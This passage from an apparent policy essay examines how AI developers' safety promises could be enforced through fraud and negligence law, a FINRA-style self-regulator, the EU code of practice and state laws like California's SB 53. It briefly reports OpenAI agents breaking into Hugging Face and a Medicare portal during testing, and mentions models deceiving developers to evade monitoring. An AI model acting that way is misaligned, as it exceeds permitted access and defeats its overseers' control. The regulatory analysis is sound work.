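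Governments have more bargaining power than most customers, and the US federal government can also use the False Claims Act. Under the Act, a supplier that knowingly defrauds the government can have to pay three times the government's loss, plus penalties. *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) concerned a Massachusetts clinic that had billed a public health programme for treatment by unlicensed and unsupervised staff. The parents of a teenage patient who had died brought the case. The Supreme Court held that a supplier can commit fraud by requesting payment while concealing that it has broken an important requirement. It did not decide whether the clinic had done so.

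If a federal contract required compliance with the September accord, an AI company that hid a failed audit and kept billing the government could face liability. The government would have to show that the audit mattered to its decision to pay, which would be difficult if officials knew about the failure and kept paying.

The False Claims Act also lets private people sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. An employee who knew about the failed audit could therefore start the case.

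### Negligence and the standard of reasonable care

Negligence law can give a published code some force even if the injured person has never read it. The leading example is *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital*, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 1965. An 18-year-old broke his leg playing college football. The hospital put it in a cast that was too tight, its staff did not respond properly to signs of damage, and he lost the leg. His lawyers showed the jury the hospital's own bylaws, the standards of a voluntary accreditation scheme and the state's licensing regulations. The court held that the jury could use all three as evidence of what reasonable care required, though none was conclusive.

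A court could treat the September accord the same way. Suppose an AI agent damages a hospital's computers, a patient is hurt, and the developer never created the internal team it promised. The patient's lawyer could argue that the whole industry regarded such a team as a reasonable precaution. *What's In A Name?* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, warns that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that didn't sign. Microsoft might therefore have to explain why it lacked a precaution that its main competitors had accepted.

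To prove that the team's absence caused the injury, the claimant would still have to show that the team would probably have caught the fault. American courts are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses when the parties are strangers, so a business that only lost sales while its website was down might recover nothing.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson thinks developers should be liable for any harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that result in hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Under such a rule, victims would not need to rely on a developer's promise, but Ferguson's suggestion does not change the law.

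### Whether liability teaches companies to promise less

Critics often object that all of these routes punish companies for making promises. A company that publishes a detailed commitment is easier to accuse than one that publishes nothing, because its opponents can quote the commitment. If lawyers respond by deleting the details, the public could end up knowing less.

In simplified form, a company that cares only about money makes a promise when

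*B* > *q* × *L*

where *B* is what the company gains from being believed, *q* is the chance that it will break the promise and *L* is what a breach would cost it. Suppose a promise to hire an auditor is worth $10 million in extra business, and breaking it costs $50 million. A company with a 5% chance of failing faces an expected cost of $2.5 million and makes the promise. A company with a 60% chance of failing faces an expected cost of $30 million and keeps quiet. There are fewer promises, but customers have better reason to believe those that remain.

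The objection is stronger for promises that a careful company might break for reasons outside its control. For example, competitors can make a commitment to pause development much more expensive to keep. With a 30% chance of breaking the promise, the expected cost in this example would be $15 million, and even a company that sincerely intended to keep it would not make it. Liability could therefore deter companies from making some of the most valuable promises, while they continue to make routine ones.

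The main reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pause commitment was competition, not the fear of lawsuits, so the decision is a weaker example than it appears. The case also shows a limit on liability, because a company can usually change a policy for the future if it does so openly. Anthropic would have been much easier to accuse of deception if it had kept the promise on its website while privately deciding to ignore it.

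American legislators and courts already try to avoid discouraging promises. Since 1995, Congress has protected listed companies from many private lawsuits over forecasts and plans if they include meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer who sued after slipping on a wet floor relied partly on the company's safety manual. The Indiana Supreme Court held that a company's internal rules do not define reasonable care, because a company may choose to be more careful than the law requires. The court wanted companies to be able to adopt good practices without making them legal duties.

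These protections also encourage vague language. After the Hewlett-Packard decision, a cautious lawyer would advise a company to express its values and avoid checkable facts. The signatories promised only to "aim" to hold a committee meeting, so they could miss the date without necessarily breaking their promise. The law on silence is similarly lenient. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over an omission under the main anti-fraud rule only if it makes another statement misleading.

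The objection is therefore partly right, but it is a better argument against relying on voluntary promises than against enforcing them. Privacy law had the same problem in the early 2000s, when an American website could often reduce its legal risk by having no privacy policy. In July 2004, California began requiring commercial websites that collected personal information from its residents to post a policy and comply with it, so they could no longer avoid liability by saying nothing. Laws that require frontier AI developers to publish safety frameworks take the same approach.

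## A self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers

The law enforces a company's public promises only indirectly, and a company can avoid even that by making no promises. A self-regulatory organisation, by contrast, is a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its member firms, often under a public regulator. During 2026, AI executives, government officials and outside writers proposed one for frontier developers. Most modelled their proposals on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

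### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit corporation funded mainly by fees from brokerage firms, but its authority comes from federal law. With narrow exceptions, a firm may not buy and sell securities for the public unless it belongs to FINRA. The firm's brokers must also pass exams and register individually. Membership therefore works as a licence for both the firm and its brokers.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. It normally invites public comment on FINRA's proposed rules and must approve most substantive changes before they take effect. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, notes that the SEC itself can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules. FINRA's board has 12 public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, and 10 governors from the industry.

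FINRA's rules have the same three tiers as a professional code. At the top, Rule 2010 requires firms to observe "high standards of commercial honor and just and equitable principles of trade". Below it are detailed rules such as Rule 3110, which requires each firm to maintain a system for supervising its staff, with written procedures. The third tier consists of regulatory notices, many of which explain how existing rules apply to something new. In a June 2024 notice, FINRA reminded firms that the supervision rule covers their use of generative AI, and that their procedures should deal with matters such as a model's accuracy. The notice created no new duties, but if a firm's chatbot misled customers, FINRA could charge the firm under the detailed rules and Rule 2010.

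FINRA's staff investigate suspected breaches, and most cases end in a settlement. A hearing panel, usually made up of a professional hearing officer and two people from the industry, decides contested cases. The firm or broker can appeal to a committee within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Penalties include fines, suspension, expulsion of a firm, and a bar, which stops a person from working for any member firm in any role. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Expulsion could have put the firm out of business before any public official had considered the case.

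FINRA oversees about 3,300 firms and more than 600,000 registered people. In recent years it has barred roughly 200 people a year, or about one in 3,000, and its fines have usually totalled between $50 million and $100 million a year. Its largest penalty was against Robinhood, an online broker, which in 2021 had to pay a $57 million fine and about $13 million to customers. In March 2025 FINRA fined Robinhood another $26 million, a little under 1% of its 2024 revenue.

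Critics find this too lenient. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, thinks some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but it applied the label to no firms in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting identified at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises on securities litigation, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, but even a much shorter list would raise the question of why FINRA applied the label to none.

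### The proposals of April to July 2026

In April 2026, Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who writes about AI governance, proposed a federally supervised body modelled on FINRA. Google took up the structure in a June white paper and called the body a "FARO". Google wanted the rules to cover foreign models too, and suggested that countries could eventually test their own companies' models and recognise one another's approvals.

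The idea gained support after the government intervened twice that summer without a settled procedure. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch its GPT-5.6 model only to partners the government had vetted. Both restrictions ended within weeks.

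Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published the best-known version of the plan on 14 July. Under his proposal, a standards body funded mostly by the industry would test frontier models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", every frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Independent experts would hold most of the seats on the board. The body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry if the dangers grew. Hassabis wanted the body working before the end of 2026.

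Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, all praised the essay. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who runs the non-profit LawZero, was more critical. According to Kahn, he understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory one, and independent audits. The condition that the tests be "effective and robust" does not meet this demand, because it includes no date and does not specify who would judge whether the tests meet it.

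Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already helped develop a similar proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The funding, the tests and the SEC's exact role were unclear. Kahn says the SEC was chosen because no other federal agency has explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. But Congress has set up similar arrangements under other agencies, and Thomas lists futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing as examples.

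### Thomas's detailed design

On 30 July Thomas published the fullest account of how such a body could work. Membership would be compulsory for any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. A federal agency would set that threshold and later replace it with a test of what a model can do. Thomas would build the agency around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

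The agency would have to approve every rule. It could also ask the organisation for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and impose its own rule if the response was inadequate. Thomas thinks this threat is necessary because, without it, a self-regulator's best strategy is to write one set of rules that satisfies the statute and then stop. By contrast, the federal energy regulator can order the electricity grid's self-regulatory organisation to propose a standard on a subject, but it cannot impose consequences if the proposal is poor.

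Examiners would audit a company's work from selecting training data to monitoring released models. Models that a company used only internally would also have to pass safety tests. Hassabis's first stage, by contrast, covers models shortly before release and would therefore have missed the agent in the Medicare incident.

Each company would also appoint safety officers, who might need a licence from the organisation before they could approve the required tests. Officers would be personally accountable and could keep their licence if they changed employers. This would limit licensing to a small group with a defined task. An officer under pressure from executives would have colleagues at other companies and could contact the organisation's board directly.

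### The body planned without government oversight

The government's version then stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, summarises what insiders told The Information, an American technology publication. The White House had drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

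OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies planned to proceed "without government oversight" and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

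The authority's planned tasks would fill much of the gap in the middle tier of rules for frontier developers. According to 李's summary, it would support outside testing before release, set standards for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors, and specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. The working group had not decided who could join, or whether the authority should run tests itself or leave them to CAISI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the authority's enforcement powers were unspecified.

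As of early December 2026, the authority does not appear to have opened. One news aggregator has reported a formal launch, but no better source is known to have confirmed it. On 2 December, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still listed a FINRA for AI among the ideas people had "floated". The signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, so the auditors may start work before any common body exists to certify them.

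Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, could contribute expertise. In October it offered, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), to help the industry develop technical practices that could later inform formal standards. The institute does not want to make these practices mandatory itself.

### The proposals compared with FINRA

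The table compares FINRA with the four American proposals whose main features are clearest.

| Body | Must firms join? | Public supervisor | Who approves the rules | Sanctions | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | Yes, to deal with the public | SEC | SEC, for most substantive rules | Fines, suspensions, bars, expulsion | Mainly members' fees |
| Thomas's design | Yes, above a computing threshold | An agency built around CAISI | The agency | Extra tests and monitoring; large fines and suspension of models by the agency | A levy on providers of computing power |
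| Hassabis's plan | No at first; later, models must pass tests to enter the US market | The federal government | Not specified | Later, exclusion from the market | Mostly industry |
| Bessent's plan | Unclear | SEC, though its role was unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Standards Authority | Undecided | None planned | No government approval planned | Not specified | Not announced |

Only Thomas's design closely follows FINRA. The Standards Authority would resemble a trade association with technical committees until it could punish its members. Hassabis's plan would begin in much the same way and come close to FINRA if it reached its second stage.

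### A federal agency on the aviation model

In June, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with statutory power to block unsafe models. The FAA must certify a new airliner's design before it enters service, and can ground the aircraft later if it proves dangerous. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Amodei's agency would have its blocking power from the first day, whereas Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews. Altman suggested a US-led forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries and companies, and those that refused to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.

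A government agency has a large advantage over a private body because no company can resign from it. Public officials would also decide how much risk the public should bear, which is not a purely technical question and not one that company executives have any special claim to answer.

A government agency can still depend on the companies it regulates, as the FAA has. It allowed Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and the United States grounded the model only after the second crash. An AI agency would probably also struggle to match the companies' expertise. Thomas thinks that sufficiently skilled staff would cost about $1 million a year each. Congress could let a government agency pay that much, but he points out that it does not pass such laws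 in practice, whereas it has repeatedly created self-regulatory organisations exempt from civil service pay limits.

He also worries about political interference, because the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. A private board would be outside that power. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, similarly prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. However, a private board would give only partial protection, because the supervising agency in Thomas's proposal would approve the rules, hear appeals and be able to veto new board members. Thomas proposes limiting the agency's power to edit the rules and letting courts review disputes. These limits might prevent some interference, but the summer's events show that a president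 can also pressure a company without going through the regulator.

Ramzanali and Lenhart draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same events. They want Congress to create a new expert agency, because rules that depend on informal negotiation are less transparent and less stable than statutes. Their agency would also handle competition and personal data protection, which would address more of the harm AI companies can do. But such a broad law would probably take longer to pass than one about a few frontier models.

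Anthropic and OpenAI kept asking for outside authority in the autumn while they were planning a private body. Amodei called on 12 September for the industry to slow down, and Altman supported him. On 23 September Altman asked the UN Security Council for national and international standards, and OpenAI also asked Washington to lead a global effort on self-improving systems. Planning a private body is compatible with these requests if the body is a temporary measure, but would conflict with them if it gave legislators a reason to wait. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the existing industry body, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to concern about risks by setting up a new organisation, which may not solve the problem.

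In September, more than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration calling for binding government oversight to replace corporate self-regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must to build trust* (2026).

### Capture by the companies that pay

Capture means a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares AI companies that pay for their own evaluations with the companies that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The agencies gave high ratings to mortgage investments that then collapsed.

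The comparison fits some schemes better than others. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could take its business to another, so the agencies had a reason to give generous ratings. A company could not do this with a single compulsory body, but it could with the private auditors under the White House accord, because each signatory chooses its own. It could also put similar pressure on a voluntary authority by threatening to leave.

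Even a compulsory body could gradually become too friendly to its members. On a board with 12 independent governors and 10 from industry, the vote is tied if one independent governor sides with industry, and industry has a majority if two do. This could happen regularly without corruption, since independent governors may hear mostly from the companies or hope to work for one later.

Thomas responds that independent governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and that each new one would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors. This should exclude people either group considers biased, but it would also let the industry reject a strong critic. He also expects rivalry to help, because each company wants examiners to scrutinise its competitors. That should work well for a rule that burdens one company more than the others,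 but would work badly for one they all dislike, such as a long delay before release.

The levy on computing would reduce any single developer's influence, because everyone who rents the machines would contribute. But Google is both a frontier developer and a large seller of computing power, so the funding would not be fully independent of developers. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests a stricter division, in which the industry could pay for shared testing equipment but not for deciding what counts as "safe". Philanthropists or taxpayers would have to fund the standards, which would cost far less than the computers needed for testing.

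Even independent examiners would need reliable tests. The council warns that the science of assessing frontier models is unsettled and that a certificate can become outdated as a system changes. The organisation would also hold secret information about every leading model, which would make it an attractive target for foreign spies. A federal agency that did the same tests would have both problems too.

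### The "cartel" charge and competition law

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, is smaller than the companies behind the Standards Authority. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but asked who would write them and whose interests they would protect.

His complaint has two parts, cost and control. Large companies already have lawyers, security teams and contacts in government. If testing a model costs $20 million, that is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion, but 20% for one with revenue of $100 million. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. That deals with most of the cost objection, but an exempt company may have to follow the rules once it grows, and by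 then its larger competitors will have written them.

Thomas would have the public agency control the threshold, because established companies would otherwise set it to suit themselves. Smaller members would elect representatives along with larger ones. The Standards Authority, by contrast, would itself develop the criteria for which models need assessment, so Gomez's charge is much stronger against it than against a public scheme. Even if the three companies do not intend to exclude anyone, their criteria could still harm a competitor.

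American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and safety is not a general excuse. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. Ten years later, in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head*, it considered a vote on a private fire-safety code. Makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had packed the meeting with new members to vote against approving plastic pipes, and the proposal failed by four votes. The court held that the leading steel company was not immune from antitrust liability merely because governments often adopted the code as law.

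Competitors may still write safety standards together, and courts usually weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. A common format for reporting incidents should be easy to defend. An agreement to delay new models would be much riskier, because it would restrict what the companies sell. Hassabis wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown, which would be one of its most valuable powers but also one of the hardest to use without legal protection.

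FINRA faces less antitrust risk because courts have held that close supervision by the SEC can displace antitrust law where the two conflict. Thomas wants Congress to write an explicit exemption for cooperation on AI safety. Until then, he suggests, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participating companies some protection from antitrust claims. Both options require the government to take part, so an entirely private Standards Authority could not use either.

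### Foreign and openly released models

Hassabis wants the tests to apply to every frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not anyone can download its weights. TechCentral points out that he does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. The gap is serious because Hassabis expects the abilities he fears to appear in open models within about 18 months.

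Thomas would place the duty on companies under US jurisdiction. A cloud provider or reseller could not offer a foreign model until the organisation had certified the version for the American market. The supervising agency would keep a register of approved models that anyone can download, and would test them at public expense. A business that used a registered model would have to declare that it had not weakened the safeguards.

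These rules could work reasonably well for a bank or hospital that rents a model from a large cloud provider. They would not stop a criminal from running a downloaded model on private computers. A federal agency would not stop this either, so the problem is a reason for international agreements, not a reason to prefer Amodei's design to Thomas's.

Foreign developers also might not accept the rules as fair. Thomas would deny them votes and board seats, partly because their staff could not obtain clearance for secret tests. This would not be unusual, since American stock exchanges already apply rules to foreign companies that did not help write them. Kahn thinks American tests could become a global standard if they were strict enough, much as many countries rely on US drug approvals. A foreign government could still build a military model that it never offered for sale in the United States.

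### What a member loses by leaving

Writing for the Roosevelt Institute in 2026, Graham Steele makes the broadest objection in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*. He argues from the history of financial regulation that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Thomas's design largely meets this objection because a public agency would approve the rules and could enforce them directly, but the Standards Authority, as the companies planned it in September, would not meet it.

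The 2008 financial crisis illustrates why the right to leave matters. From 2004 the SEC supervised the largest American investment banks under a voluntary programme. By late September 2008, Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had agreed to emergency sales, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had come under a different regulator. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme, saying that "voluntary regulation does not work" and blaming the banks' freedom to opt in or out. The programme also had weak supervisors, and a public agency ran it, so its failure is not direct evidence about private bodies. But any body that companies can leave will have the same difficulty, whether it is public or private.

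A voluntary body cannot make a member give up more than the member would lose by leaving, whatever its rulebook allows. Suppose the Standards Authority finds a serious fault in a member's new model and tells the company to delay its release by a month, which would cost the company $300 million. If resigning would cost it only $100 million in lost customers, a company that cared only about money would resign and release the model. A fine would not help, because the company would also resign rather than pay a fine of more than $100 million.

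The result changes if the law allows only members to sell in the market. If leaving would lose the company $10 billion a year in American sales, it would accept the delay. FINRA's fines may be too low, but brokers pay them because a firm that left would have to stop serving the public. Amodei's agency would not need this threat, since a company cannot leave its jurisdiction without leaving the country's market.

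A voluntary body could discourage companies from leaving in other ways. Hassabis hopes that companies will value the prestige of having a model classed as "frontier". Prestige may persuade a company to submit its first model, when it expects to pass, but is unlikely to keep the company in the scheme after a model fails. Government contracts would be a stronger incentive, especially for companies that sell a lot to the government. Thomas suggests making federal purchases conditional on compliance even before Congress passes a law.

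Customers, insurers and cloud providers could also insist on membership, as banks and insurers do with chartered surveyors. Cloud providers would have the most power, because few companies can train a frontier model without renting computers. But if Google and the other members agreed to cut off a company that had left, they would risk an antitrust case. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to a non-member broker in Texas, without telling him why or giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court held that this was not exempt from antitrust law. A private authority would need to offer fair hearings before it could safely use such a sanction, and even then it would have less legal protection than a body that Congress had authorised.

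## Laws that enforce codes against companies outside any professional body

A company can resign from a private standards authority, but it can usually avoid a statute only by leaving the market. Legislators give codes legal force in three main ways. The European Union lets a company show that it complies with the law by following a voluntary code. California, New York and Illinois require each company to publish its own rules and follow them. Australia plans to have the state set the standards, and Britain already gives legal weight to some codes that public bodies write.

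### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Under Article 55, the provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties.

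The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of the detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk, and divides ten commitments into more specific measures.

| Layer | What it requires | Whom it covers |
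|---|---|---|
| Legal duty (Article 55) | A report to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" | Every provider of a model with systemic risk |
| Commitment 9 | Processes and resources for tracking, documenting and reporting serious incidents | Signatories |
| Measure 9.3 | A first report within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | Signatories |

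These deadlines start when the provider learns of its model's involvement, so a company that is slow to review its records gets more time, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case. The AI Act also applies to models on the European market, but it is less clear how far the duty extends to models that developers use only internally.

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

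Meta still has to obey Article 55. A provider that does not follow the code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The Commission suggests that the provider compare its own measures with the code's and explain the differences, and warns that the provider may receive more requests for information. This is a form of comply-or-explain in which a public authority judges the explanation. Signing the code does not guarantee compliance with the Act, but the Commission must take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

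The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

No fine under these powers is known as of early December 2026. Four months is too short to show that the Commission is lenient, since it took about 13 months to investigate and fine Apple and Meta under another law, the Digital Markets Act. Providers also have until August 2027 to bring models on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

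### Publishing a framework and following it

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, what results would cause concern, which safeguards it uses and how it protects its model weights. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The company must comply with its framework. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and the reasons for the change.

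The company must also publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The public does not see the summaries sent to the office.

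New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take the same approach. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, most of the Illinois duties start in January 2028, but a ban on false statements starts a year earlier. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the American think tank CSIS, found that such laws share four core requirements with the EU code: companies must have a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. The table compares the three states.

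| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Developers covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
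| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes, for certain employees | None, according to CSIS | Yes |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yes, every year |

Each of the three laws applies to developers whose models are available in its state, wherever the company is based. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

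The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the deadline. Under California's SB 53, the theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. An analysis for the California Legislature lists this requirement among the amendments that narrowed the bill. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring can count without an injury, but only if its behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, so SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report either incident.

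### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 has produced more disclosure than enforcement so far. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies know the most about their own models, so the state trusts them to design their risk management and disclose the evidence for it. Public bodies then check the companies' claims. Detailed rules could lock in bad policy if they come too early, but waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks, so the law is meant to produce evidence for later decisions.

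A year after the law passed, however, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California still has to make some basic choices about which companies such policies should cover, how detailed the companies' frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. They also want the state to strengthen its system for evaluating companies' claims, which suggests that verification has developed more slowly than disclosure. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One now works for the Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic, while an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI. They know the subject well, but independent evidence on compliance would still be valuable.

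In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the group's view that this may have broken SB 53. The group could use the disclosures to compare what OpenAI had promised with what it had published, but it could not sue, because only the attorney general can enforce these duties. No penalty under SB 53 is known.

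California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. He had announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on the company at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

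The suit relies on general laws against public nuisances and unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), which does not mention SB 53, reports that Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards.

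These remedies could cost OpenAI far more than the $1 million maximum under SB 53. But Bonta has to persuade a court that careless testing was a public nuisance or that the company's safety claims were deceptive. Under SB 53, he would only have to prove that a company broke a rule in its own framework, if the framework contained a relevant one.

### Employees who report a danger

An outsider may never learn that a company has broken its framework, so enforcement depends partly on employees. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

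This would help the engineer in the earlier example, who learns that colleagues cut a safety test short. The professional codes left her unsure whether she could disclose confidential results. If her job includes assessing these risks and the company's framework promised the full test, SB 53 protects her when she reports the breach to the attorney general. If the company then demotes her, she can sue. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* explains that once an employee shows a violation, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its conduct. Courts can also order the company to pay her legal fees.

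Her position would be weaker if she were a contractor, because amendments removed contractors from the bill's protections. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the late changes for narrowing who qualifies. An engineer who designs the chatbot's interface, for example, could find the same evidence but would probably not be a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a suspected breach of the law to the authorities, but not necessarily for reporting a danger that involved no breach.

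Illinois also bans retaliation and requires anonymous internal channels. Mondaq lists whistleblower protections among the duties in all three states, while CSIS finds none in New York's RAISE Act. CSIS is more likely to be right because it compared the laws provision by provision. New York's general employment law does, however, protect some people who report dangers to public safety. Unlike SB 53, EU law also protects contractors and former employees who report breaches of the AI Act.

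### Standards that the state sets or approves

A public body can also write the code itself, under statutory powers. British law has used such codes for decades, and some have more legal force than others. A driver who ignores the advice in the Highway Code does not automatically commit an offence, but a court may treat the lapse as evidence of careless driving. Approved codes on workplace safety have more force. If an employer has not followed a relevant provision, a criminal court must find that it broke the underlying law unless it shows that it complied in some other way.

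The Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, is preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making, which Parliament can reject before it takes effect. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, breaking a provision of such a code does not by itself make an organisation liable, but courts and the commissioner must take the provision into account when it is relevant. The actuaries' guidance has a similar role in disciplinary hearings, although considering it there is optional.

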